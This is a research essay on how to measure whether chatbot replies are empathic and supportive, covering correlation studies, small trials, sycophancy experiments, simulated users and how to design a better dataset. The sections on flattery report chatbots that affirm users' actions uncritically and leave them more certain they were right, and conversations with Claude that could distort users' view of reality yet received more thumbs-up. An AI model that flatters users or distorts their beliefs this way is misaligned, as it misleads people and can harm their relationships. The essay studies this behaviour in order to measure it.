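|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.46 | 21% |
| Number of weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in depression score | 0.13 | 2% |

The categories covered much more than empathy, so a single empathy score would probably not exceed 0.13 here. Still, more supportive counselling was associated with better outcomes. Most of the researchers worked for Lyssn and one worked for Talkspace, but a figure as low as 0.13 for depression does little to promote either company.

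Changes in symptoms are harder to measure than satisfaction, because errors in the first and last questionnaires both affect the difference between them. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and clients' first and last scores correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change is

(0.85 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63.

Dividing 0.13 by the square root of 0.63 gives about 0.16, so with these assumed but realistic values, noise explains very little of the difference between 0.13 and 0.46. A developer will get a much more favorable result by checking a text measure against users' satisfaction than against their symptoms.

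Time spent in counselling is a poor measure of improvement. A slide in Crisis Now's *Crisis Jam Tech Corner* (2024) groups the same project's data by providers' empathy scores. Clients of low-scoring providers stayed for a median of 6 weeks, and clients of high-scoring providers stayed for 23. The difference is large, but people leave counselling because they feel better as well as because they are disappointed.

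*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomised trial that compared a generative AI tool with fixed-content digital workbooks. The tool kept people more engaged, but it did not reduce anxiety or depression significantly more than the workbooks did. Participants who chose to use its personalised features had a larger reduction in anxiety, but they may simply have been more motivated.

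When certain language in a transcript is associated with improvement, the improvement may have caused the language. If Ruth has managed two visits to the care home, her counsellor can praise her for them, and that praise will appear in the transcript whether or not it helped her.

### When the model reads the client's words

A model that reads both sides of a conversation can do better, though the reason may have little to do with empathy. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate the alliance between clients and counsellors who communicated only in writing. When GPT-4 was given detailed guidelines, its ratings correlated with experts' at about 0.5. They also correlated at about 0.3 with clients' ratings on the Outcome Rating Scale, which covers personal wellbeing, relationships,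 social roles and life in general.

Clients rate how their lives are going, not what the session did for them, but the researchers treat these ratings as a measure of how effective each session was. A client who is doing well will probably sound hopeful and cooperative, which could lead GPT-4 to rate the alliance as strong.

Simpler software can pick up the same information. Researchers in Sentio University's *New Sentio Collaboration Study* ran a sentiment model, which rates how positive or negative language is, on 751 online therapy sessions. Clients' sentiment correlated at −0.31 with their scores on a questionnaire about distress and functioning, so clients who spoke more negatively tended to be doing worse. Therapists' sentiment did not correlate with clients' scores. A program that only measured how negatively the client spoke would therefore have a correlation about as large as GPT-4's.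 It could help identify clients in difficulty, but it could not be used to judge a counsellor's replies.

Clients' language is also a poor measure of whether empathy improves their wellbeing. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, clients disclosed slightly more after an empathic turn from the therapist (a standardised coefficient of 0.086). They also expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety and fear (0.118) and less enjoyment (−0.037). A developer who measured the outcome by the sentiment of the client's next message would conclude that empathy does harm. But Ruth might need to say how guilty she feels before she can do anything about it.

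Another problem with the GPT-4 study is that its 859 sessions came from only 82 clients and nine counsellors, and sessions with the same client are not independent. If they were, the confidence interval around 0.3 would run from 0.24 to 0.36. If each client's sessions were so alike that they counted as one observation, it would run from 0.09 to 0.49. The correct width is somewhere between these two, and having so few counsellors adds further uncertainty. A better test of whether good sessions lead to improvement would compare each session with the same client's average, and then with how the client was doing at the next session.

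### From score to feeling to outcome

These findings make it possible to estimate how well a score for a reply's wording should predict later wellbeing. GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.20 with people's ratings of their human partners in Liu and colleagues' data. Clients' ratings of therapists' empathy correlate with outcome at about 0.3. If a score is connected with later wellbeing only through what the recipient feels, the expected correlation is

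0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

That correlation accounts for less than half of 1 per cent of the variance. In randomly chosen pairs of recipients, the one whose reply scored higher would be better off later about 52 times in 100. On Zhang and colleagues' distress index, a score one standard deviation higher would go with about 0.04 points less distress at the end of therapy, compared with an average improvement of 0.62 points. A better judge would help only modestly. With the correlation of about 0.37 that GPT-4o reached in SENSE-7, the correlation between scores and later improvement would be 0.11.

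A correlation of 0.06 is also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 2,200 people for an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual significance level. With Zhang and colleagues' 610 clients, the chance is roughly one in three, so their result for empathy is consistent with either a very weak link or none.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that no other path connects the score to the outcome. Without that assumption, links of 0.2 and 0.3 are compatible with any correlation from −0.87 to 0.99 between the two. For example, a reply might suggest that Ruth ring the care home before she visits, which could make the visit go better without making her feel understood. A scorer that rewarded such replies would predict her wellbeing better than a correlation of 0.06 implies. One that rewarded taking her side against her brother might do worse, if that prolonged the quarrel.

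There is some evidence that observers' ratings of therapists predict outcomes partly for reasons other than how understood clients feel. Observers' ratings correlate with outcome at 0.25, and clients' own ratings at 0.32. If observers' ratings predicted outcome only because they tracked what clients felt, they would have to correlate with clients' ratings at about 0.78 (0.25 / 0.32). Elliott and colleagues describe that correlation as only moderate. Observers may notice some skill that helps clients without making them feel understood. They may also hear that a client is already making progress and rate the therapist more generously, which would raise the correlation but wouldn't help anyone write better replies.

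### Severity can make empathy look helpful

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the same therapist tended to get lower empathy scores with clients who were more distressed at intake. Those clients would usually still be more distressed at the end, so low empathy scores and bad outcomes would go together even if empathy made no difference. This bias is the opposite of the one in daily life, where people in worse trouble tend to get more help, which can make help look harmful.

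The size of this bias is the product of two correlations. If distress at intake correlates at −0.15 with the empathy score and at 0.6 with final distress, it creates a correlation of −0.15 × 0.6 = −0.09 between empathy and final distress. The two input values are assumed, but the result is close to the −0.08 the researchers found for empathy before any adjustment. The unadjusted correlation between reflections and final distress was −0.09. After they adjusted for distress at intake and separated the two comparisons, the link with empathy disappeared.

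Nobody knows why the more distressed clients got lower scores. Perhaps therapists had to spend those sessions on urgent practical matters, or perhaps very distressed clients were harder to understand. The software might also have made more mistakes when people were upset. Each explanation would produce the same pattern, but only some would justify retraining the therapists.

Adjusting for an intake questionnaire removes only the differences that the questionnaire measures. Two clients may both start at 1.9 on the distress index, but one has a supportive family and a short-lived problem. She will probably recover faster, and she may also be easier to empathise with. Records from a support forum usually lack even that questionnaire. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of reply, which also evens out unmeasured differences.

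### Six weeks with a coaching chatbot

The exercise-coaching study by Li and colleagues comes closer to this design. All three versions of its chatbot used GPT-4o and followed the same plan for each conversation. The researchers set the order in which participants used them. Only the most empathetic version looked for remarks that called for empathy and modelled its answers to them on health professionals' replies.

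Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 237 of the conversations on EPITOME's three mechanisms. The version instructed not to be empathetic scored significantly lower on all three, so the instructions had changed the wording. The other two versions did not differ significantly from each other, which suggests that an ordinary chatbot scores about as high on this rubric as a specially designed one.

The main outcome was walking. Participants reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, each give or take about 700 steps. These differences were not significant. Step counts rose over the six weeks with all three versions. Some participants said the regular check-ins held them accountable, which any of the versions could do.

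Participants' intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one, by about 0.08 points a week on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that empathy can work without users noticing it. This is possible, but the result is too small and uncertain to be strong evidence for it. The same participants rated the unempathetic version slightly higher on average for usefulness and at least as high for relieving stress, though these differences were again not significant.

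The study's EPITOME scores look more impressive when correlated with participants' answers after each conversation. Scores for emotional reactions correlated with how useful people found the advice (rho = 0.25), their intention to follow it (0.16) and their confidence (0.14). From these figures alone, warmer replies seem to make coaching more useful.

But the 13 main participants rated the least warm version most useful on average. The positive correlation must therefore come mostly from differences between people or between conversations with the same version. Someone who is enjoying the programme may write more about her feelings, get more sympathy and also rate the advice highly. Comparing versions avoids this problem because the researchers chose the version. A developer who saw only the correlation might make the chatbot more sympathetic and find that it made no difference.

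The study is too small to settle whether empathy helps people exercise. Each participant also switched versions every week, so the effects of one version could have carried over into the next. And what helps people exercise may differ from what helps them with grief or loneliness. A participant who wants to walk more may not need sympathy, and several said they didn't need an empathetic coach.

### How large a trial would need to be

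A trial could randomly assign people in Ruth's position to one of two chatbots that give the same practical suggestions but differ in how much empathy they express. Each person would use the same chatbot for several weeks, and researchers would measure their wellbeing some time after that. Keeping everything else equal would be hard, because instructions to be more empathetic can also make replies longer or leave less room for advice, and either could affect the result.

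Suppose the two versions differ by one standard deviation on an empathy score, and the whole of the 0.06 correlation is causal. The warmer version would then improve wellbeing by about 0.06 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 / *d*² people:

| True benefit (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
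|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 0.28 | 200 |

A university laboratory could manage the last of these, and a company with millions of users could manage all three. At that scale, even a benefit of 0.06 might be worth having, since changing the wording costs almost nothing.

Dropouts could still bias the comparison. The coaching study began with 33 people, and 18 did not complete the six weeks. Half of those who left had their last conversation with the unempathetic version, a third with the standard one and a sixth with the most empathetic. With so few people, an imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. But if a less empathetic chatbot does make more people quit, those who remain will be the ones who didn't mind its manner, and the chatbot will seem less harmful than it was. To avoid this, the researchers would have to ask everyone they had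 assigned how they were doing a month later, including people who stopped replying in the first week.

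## The recipient's own report: its faults, and what a better ground truth would record

To compare two chatbots or test an empathy scorer, researchers can use the recipient's own rating, an expert's judgement of the reply, or the recipient's wellbeing some time later. These standards can favour different replies, so the choice between them can decide which chatbot scores higher.

### The case for each standard

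How supported Ruth feels is a fact about her, so if she says a reply left her feeling alone, an expert who reads the transcript and concludes that she felt supported is wrong. She also knows things about her family that no onlooker knows, and as an adult she can decide what sort of comfort she wants. In psychotherapy research, clients' ratings of empathy predict outcomes at least as well as anyone else's.

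Recipients know how a reply makes them feel, but experts may be better at judging whether it will help. A clinician who has worked with hundreds of families may recognise the kind of comfort that keeps a quarrel going, which Ruth could miss when reading a single reply on a bad night. Experts can also judge a reply before anyone receives it, which matters if the reply is dangerous.

Most people care about support because of its effect on later wellbeing, and measuring that effect requires no theory of what good support looks like. Suppose people are randomly assigned to get blunt or warm replies. If those who got blunt replies are sleeping better a month later, the blunt replies did more good, whatever the recipients and experts thought of them. This measure would even count help that recipients never noticed. Its practical weakness is that one reply has very little influence on a month of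 someone's life.

### Two replies that separate them

Suppose Ruth's brother regrets what he said and has rung twice to apologise. She didn't pick up because she assumed he was ringing to accuse her again. A chatbot tells her, "He's making you carry his guilt. You gave four years and he gave two Christmases. You don't owe him a call." She feels better at once, but she doesn't ring back, and they don't speak for a year.

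This reply is excellent by Ruth's own rating that night. An expert would probably mark it down for endorsing her view of her brother. Her later wellbeing would also count against it, but only if the researchers waited long enough, because she might still feel vindicated after a month.

If the expert got this right, it would be partly by luck, because the transcript contains nothing about the brother's regret. If he had been ringing to shout at her, the same words might have been what she needed. Chi and colleagues, who measured how often chatbots endorse a user's account of events, acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. So an expert can identify endorsement in a text but often can't tell whether it will do harm.

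Now suppose the friend writes: "You've driven past twice. Your mum doesn't know why you're not coming. Stop punishing yourself and go in." Ruth is furious and rates the text 1 out of 7. Three weeks and four visits later, she calls it the most useful thing anyone said to her. Her own report of the same text is therefore negative or positive depending on when someone asks.

Experts might well agree with Ruth's first verdict, because many of them mark down unsolicited advice. The reply would score well on her later wellbeing if the visits did her good. But her mother may not recognise her, and Ruth could be glad she went and still sleep worse. The reply would then score badly on a wellbeing questionnaire, even though it helped her do what she thought was right.

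Her later gratitude isn't fully reliable either. People tend to think well of blunt advice that worked out, and someone who fell out with her friend over it may not answer the follow-up survey. To find out whether blunt replies help overall, researchers would have to assign them at random and then survey every recipient.

Recipients' own reports are best for measuring how supported they felt, expert ratings for identifying what a reply does, and later measures for showing whether it helped. A good dataset would record the three separately, because a combined score would hide cases where a change to a chatbot improves one and worsens another.

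### Flattery that feels like support

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily, contain real cases like the chatbot's reply about the brother. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a model that endorsed their actions and others got one that disapproved. These participants were recipients, and all their ratings were on seven-point scales:

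| Recipient's answer | Effect of the flattering model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the model | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would choose the flattering model. The last two rows may or may not show harm, because nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The flattering model was also compared with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may have arisen because disapproval made people humbler.

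*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering and neutral chatbots in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. This suggests that disapproval contributed to the earlier result, although the two teams asked different questions.

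In their three-week main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about their own lives, on topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot consistently felt more understood by it, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. But they reported being slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral chatbot). They spent no less time with others, and their mood was no different.

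So felt support went up, one later outcome went down a little and another didn't change. Anyone who proposes later wellbeing as the standard has to say which aspect they mean, preferably before seeing the results. Satisfaction with other people was an exploratory measure, so the finding is more tentative.

The researchers produced the neutral chatbot's replies by having the model remove any validating language in a second pass. Users of the flattering version may have felt more understood not only because it agreed with them but also because it acknowledged their feelings, as a good friend would. Separating these two effects would require a chatbot that is warm about the person's feelings but impartial about the quarrel.

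There is much less evidence on replies that people dislike at first. The nearest parallel is a trial with 2,302 people, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Participants spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Getting advice temporarily lowered wellbeing, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. A researcher who measured wellbeing only at the end of the conversation would have concluded that the advice did harm. The trial doesn't show, however, that anyone came to value a reply they had disliked.

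### What people overlook

People may not recognise flattery reliably enough for researchers to simply ask them about it. In Chi and colleagues' study, a majority vote of lay onlookers caught only 60 per cent of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked, though with just 30 instances the true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. The same onlookers caught 86 per cent of the soothing that both raters had marked.

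Endorsement was hard for the experts too. Their weighted kappa with each other was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 30 instances were clear enough for both experts to agree on. Lay people may therefore miss more of the subtle instances, but it is also less certain that those exist.

Recipients might do better or worse than these onlookers. Ruth knows that her brother has rung twice, which could make her doubt a reply that condemns him, but she also has a strong motive to believe it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that recipients do worse, because their participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own views.

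People's ratings of a reply can also be a poor guide to how much it influenced them. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI. They rated its quality higher and trusted it more when they thought a person had written it, but a flattering reply shifted their view of who was right by about as much under either label.

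### Top marks and general goodwill

Recipients' ratings also have ordinary measurement faults, one of which is that most of them are high. When employees in Suh and colleagues' study rated their own conversations with a chatbot, 47 per cent of the conversations were at the top level. If a new version improved everyone's experience by one full step on the five-point scale, those ratings couldn't go up, and the average would rise by only 0.53. Kumar and colleagues suspected that their recipients marked generously, which would leave even less room for ratings to rise. Statements that are harder to agree with, such as "It understood something I hadn't managed to say", would help, as would asking recipients to compare two replies instead of grading one.

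A second fault is that recipients who like a helper tend to rate everything about the helper highly. Elliott and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Alan Gurman of more than 20 studies, most of which used the questionnaire on which clients rate their own therapists. Clients' empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with their ratings of congruence (genuineness), at 0.53 with positive regard (the sense that the therapist respects and cares about them), and at only 0.28 with unconditionality (how steady that regard is).

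When researchers analysed the scale totals together, they usually found one general factor that included empathy. Clients may still be able to tell empathy from warmth. The totals may rise together because therapists who understand their clients are also more genuine and caring, and analyses of individual questions have sometimes found empathy as a separate factor.

The overlap between felt empathy and regard still matters for testing a scorer, because a score can predict felt empathy without measuring understanding. Suppose a scorer detects only friendly wording, and its scores correlate at 0.3 with how much regard people feel. If regard correlates at 0.53 with felt empathy, and the scores are related to felt empathy only through regard, they will correlate with felt empathy at 0.3 × 0.53, or about 0.16. The best team in the WASSA competition predicted partners' empathy ratings with a correlation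 of 0.19. To rule out this explanation, researchers could ask recipients how much they liked the helper and check whether the score still predicts felt empathy among people who liked the helper equally.

### Thanks in the text

Because surveys take effort, developers often look for signs of satisfaction that users leave without being asked. The simplest is a thank-you, but observers in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* often saw gratitude that customers had not reported. Of the gratitude labels, 56 per cent came only from the observer and 28 per cent from both, so customers had reported gratitude in about a third of the cases where observers saw it.

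Some of the mismatch was between similar emotions. For example, customers who reported relief were often labeled as grateful, which would be harmless for most purposes. But observers also make larger mistakes. When Li and colleagues merged the emotions people had marked in their own social media posts into seven broad groups, observers still often chose the wrong group.

Thanks can also mean that the conversation is over. In the customer service chats, gratitude was especially common after the operator offered help offline, which often meant passing the customer on to someone else. It was much less common after the operator expressed empathy. Customers trying to change a flight don't want the same things as someone in Ruth's position, so the finding about empathy may not carry over. The finding about offline help probably does, because people in her position may also say "thanks, that helps"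 to end a conversation politely.

### Coming back for more

Companies already record whether users return, which is some evidence that users find a chatbot useful, but people may also return for reasons that have little to do with its benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about their own situation with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Of these people, 54.6 per cent said they would most want to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say it had given the most useful advice.

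Continued use also affects the ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Changes in how close they felt to it and how useful they found it came more from repeated conversations than from whether it had personal information about them. If people have used a chatbot for months, some of its high rating may come from familiarity, and some from the fact that people who disliked it have already left.

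The thumbs-up button is a little better, since the recipient at least expresses an opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than usual to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had the potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their view of reality. Where the distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings were above average if it had affected users' view of reality, but well below average if it had affected their value judgements or actions.

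One plausible explanation is that people rate a chatbot poorly when they regret something it led them to do, but can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. Ruth could later regret sending her brother a message that a chatbot had drafted. But if it had convinced her that he was malicious, she would probably thank it. Few users press the rating button, though, and those who do may not be typical.

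### Simulated recipients

Another substitute is a language model that plays the recipient. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a model a character to play, with a personality, a troubling situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent. After each reply from the chatbot under test, the model estimates how the character's emotions have changed, updates a numerical score and writes the character's private thoughts. The final score is the chatbot's mark.

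Scoring by a simulated person has advantages over an LLM judge with a rubric. Each simulated person wants something specific, so the same warm paragraph can please one and irritate another, and the score depends on the whole conversation.

The main evidence that the simulated person's emotion scores are accurate is their correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that clients use to rate their therapists. Here DeepSeek-V3, which also played the simulated person by default, did the rating instead of a client. It read the simulated person's thoughts and judged how well they matched 12 of the inventory's statements. The correlation therefore shows that the emotion scores are consistent with the thoughts that came with them, but a real person might have felt something quite different.

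*EmoHarbor* (2026) also uses a model to generate the user's thoughts, but gives them to LLM judges along with the user's profile. The judges' ratings then correlated better with human ratings, especially on the more subjective and personal qualities. The generated thoughts are still guesses, and the test that matters would compare the judges' ratings with those of people who received the support themselves.

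Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer service tasks that researchers usually give to simulated users, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, and quietly tried something else where people would have complained. Their ratings were also too generous, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 per cent of the scale. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes the same excessive cooperation in simulated help-seekers, who tend to be easy to help and rarely resist advice or hold things back.

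An overly cooperative simulation would be most misleading about the friend's blunt text, because a simulated Ruth would probably take the advice politely and go. Simulations are useful for finding obvious failures before real people encounter them, but their scores shouldn't replace recipients' ratings until someone has simulated a set of real people and found that each simulation's ratings match that person's own.

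### Better questions for recipients

Since the substitutes are weak, it makes sense for researchers to ask recipients better questions. "How empathic was this reply?" elicits an overall impression, and people may answer it as if reviewing a product. Two kinds of scale from research on close relationships are more specific.

Perceived responsiveness, which Maisel and Gable measured in their diary study of couples, covers feeling understood, valued and cared about. Asking about these separately could show what a reply lacked. Ruth might feel that a chatbot understood her situation but didn't care what happened to her. Experiments with AI labels have found much the same pattern. The answers would probably overlap a lot, so researchers should check that the three scores predict different things before reporting them separately.

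On a regulatory effectiveness scale, recipients report whether the exchange helped them understand the situation and feel able to manage it. This would be particularly useful for the friend's text, because Ruth could be furious with her friend that night and still admit that she saw more clearly what she was doing and what to do next. A low responsiveness score with a high effectiveness score would identify replies worth following up, whereas a single rating of 1 out of 7 would not show that they had helped.

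The scale is much less useful against flattery. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral chatbot. The flattering one made people feel more confident and clearer about their next steps (*d* = 0.39), but they did not report getting more practical advice or new perspectives from it. A reply that wrongly convinces Ruth that her brother is malicious may make her feel that she understands her situation. The scale would record that feeling even though she is mistaken.

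A dataset therefore also needs a measure of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots designed to be high in sycophancy scored far above those designed to be low (*d* = 2.32), so people can detect it when it is that pronounced. Detecting subtler sycophancy will still require trained raters.

### What to record

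A better dataset would combine these questions with information about the person and a fair comparison between replies:

| What to record | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants (comfort, advice, practical help, an ally) | Before any reply | Testing whether the reply matched the need |
| Who they think is replying, and how well they know them | Before and after | Separating the words from the relationship |
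| Mood | Just before and just after | Separating the effect of the reply from the mood they arrived in |
| Ratings of each reply | At the end of the conversation | Finding the reply that went wrong |
| Ratings of the whole conversation | At the end | Felt empathy and felt support |
| A second rating of the same conversation | After a few days | Finding replies that people resent first and value later |
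| Wellbeing, and what they did | After a few days and again after a few weeks | Later benefit or harm |

The person has to state what they want before reading the reply, or they may decide afterwards that they wanted whatever they got. The mood questions should cover agitation as well as how good or bad the person feels, because El-Tawil and colleagues found that software could not recover agitation from what people said. Asking for a rating after every message would interrupt the conversation and could change it. Suh and colleagues avoided this by having people review the replies after the conversation.

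Follow-up questions about behaviour should be concrete. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 76 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did about 60 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies. Some of the second group may have taken up a suggestion about their hobby, but others may have said yes just to be agreeable. That is less likely with a question such as "Have you been inside the care home?"

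Researchers should randomly assign the reply or chatbot each person gets. Otherwise, differences in people's need and the severity of their problems will distort every comparison. Every reply should be one that a reasonable helper might send. Researchers can compare a warm reply with a practical one without making anyone read a callous one.

### The same reply for many people

The dataset should also have many recipients for each reply and many replies for each recipient. Researchers need both to separate the effects of particular reply-recipient pairs from other differences in ratings, and so work out how well any scorer could do. Existing datasets rarely allow this, because each reply usually goes to one person.

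That is reasonable, because "He did two Christmases in four years" makes sense only to Ruth. To give the same reply to many people, researchers would have to recruit people with much the same trouble. They might find 60 people who have recently moved a parent into care and divide them into six groups of ten. Everyone in a group would read and rate the same eight replies in random order, each as an answer to their own message. That would give ten ratings for each of 48 replies. Some people should rate the replies again a week later, so that researchers can tell a lasting reaction from a passing mood.

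Replies general enough for ten people will leave out the personal details that may matter most, so this design would probably make recipients seem more alike than they are. In a second part of the dataset, several helpers, either people or chatbots, could each write individual replies to many recipients, with each recipient hearing from several helpers. The variance split would then apply to helpers rather than to particular texts.

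Neither part combines neatly with the follow-up. If Ruth reads eight replies in one evening, nobody can tell which of them affected her week. Researchers should therefore give the people they follow for weeks one chatbot or style of reply throughout, and have a separate group do the comparisons.

### Baselines a scorer has to beat

A scorer's correlation with recipients' ratings means little until we compare it with that of a much simpler method. The first baseline is reply length. If word count predicts the ratings as well as the scorer does, there is no evidence that the scorer has detected empathy.

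The second baseline is the average rating that the same recipient gave to other conversations, leaving out the one to be predicted. In Suh and colleagues' data, stable differences between users accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in overall ratings. If the other 80 per cent varies independently from one conversation to the next, the average of five other ratings will correlate with a new rating at

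0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/5) ≈ 0.33.

GPT-4o's scores, based on the full conversation, correlated with ratings in that study at about 0.37. A method based only on the user's habits could come close to that.

GPT-4o had no access to a user's other ratings, so the two methods may still capture different things, and combining them might predict much better than either alone. Researchers could first predict the ratings from length and the person's average, then add the score and see how much more variance this explains. They could also subtract each person's average rating from their ratings and their average score from their scores. The remaining differences would show whether the scores distinguish Ruth's good conversations from her bad ones, which a developer needs to know to improve the replies.

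### How many recipients?

For a correlation of *r*, the number of independent recipients a study needs is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. For an *r* of 0.2, *z* is 0.203 and *n* is about 194. For an *r* of 0.1, *n* is about 780.

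These have to be different people. Five ratings from each of 40 people make 200 ratings, but if 20 per cent of the variance comes from stable differences between people, they may be equivalent to as few as about 111 independent ratings (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)). Some people will also drop out. About 16 per cent of those with a chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment did not finish all 12 sessions, and at that rate a study would have to recruit 230 people to keep 194.

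Measuring a correlation precisely also takes more people than detecting one. With 194 people and an observed correlation of 0.2, the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so the scorer could be nearly useless or respectable. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,400 people. A study meant to rank chatbots also needs many chatbots.

Comparing groups takes similar numbers of people. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each of their three groups, for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations while allowing for several tests. With a single test at the usual significance level, groups of that size would have about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found on satisfaction with other people.

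### What it would cost

Money is a fairly small obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for five sessions that averaged 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. That comes to about $47 a person, so paying 230 people would cost about $11,000, and paying 1,400 would cost about $66,000. Recruitment fees, follow-up surveys, expert ratings and staff would add to this, but a company that runs a popular chatbot could easily afford it.

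The larger problem is who this money would attract. Most of these experiments recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and often gave them a topic to discuss. Someone who talks about boundaries because a study assigned the topic may respond differently from Ruth, who wrote because she couldn't sleep. A smaller study of people who had sought support through a forum or a carers' charity would be slower and cost more per person, but it would better test how a scorer performs when people actually want support.

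### Privacy

A dataset like this would hold people's private troubles together with their moods, relationships and later behaviour. Removing names isn't enough to protect them. Ruth's brother would recognise himself from the two Christmases, and he never agreed to take part. Suh and colleagues could not fully anonymise 23 of the conversations in their study, even though many were only information tasks.

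Akbulut and colleagues let participants skip any question about their background. After explaining the purpose of the study, they offered to permanently delete participants' data, including the conversations. That offer loses most of its value once a dataset is public, because nobody can delete every copy. Researchers could instead publish the ratings and keep the conversations on a secure server. Developers would submit a scorer and receive its correlations with recipients' ratings without seeing the messages. This would also keep the conversations out of new models' training data, where their presence would make the test less meaningful with each release.

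### Asking people in distress

Sharma and colleagues measured expressed empathy instead of surveying people in distress, citing the risk of such surveys as one reason. That risk depends on who takes part and what researchers ask of them. Researchers in the flattery experiments kept it low by choosing milder problems. Cheng and colleagues, for example, wrote in their 2025 preprint that they focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures.

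Luettgau and colleagues checked every chatbot message with a program trained on the judgements of licensed professionals, and regenerated any that it flagged as harmful before participants saw it. They later reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09 per cent of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them details of mental health services. No participant reported seeing anything harmful or distressing.

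A pilot can find problems that a filter for harmful advice would miss. Akbulut and colleagues piloted their chatbots with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main study.

A study should be able to pass a person in crisis to a trained human at once, stop asking them for ratings, and make clear that support doesn't depend on answering. Researchers would then lose data from some of the people for whom a bad reply is most dangerous, so the results could not show that a chatbot or a scorer is safe for them.

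A short survey seems a small burden for people like Ruth, who are unhappy but not in danger, and she could ignore it. Developers already send replies to people in her position every day, and they tune those replies to raise scores that nobody has checked with her. Asking her three questions the next morning would add little risk, and her answers could correct a score that affects the replies many other people read when they are unhappy.
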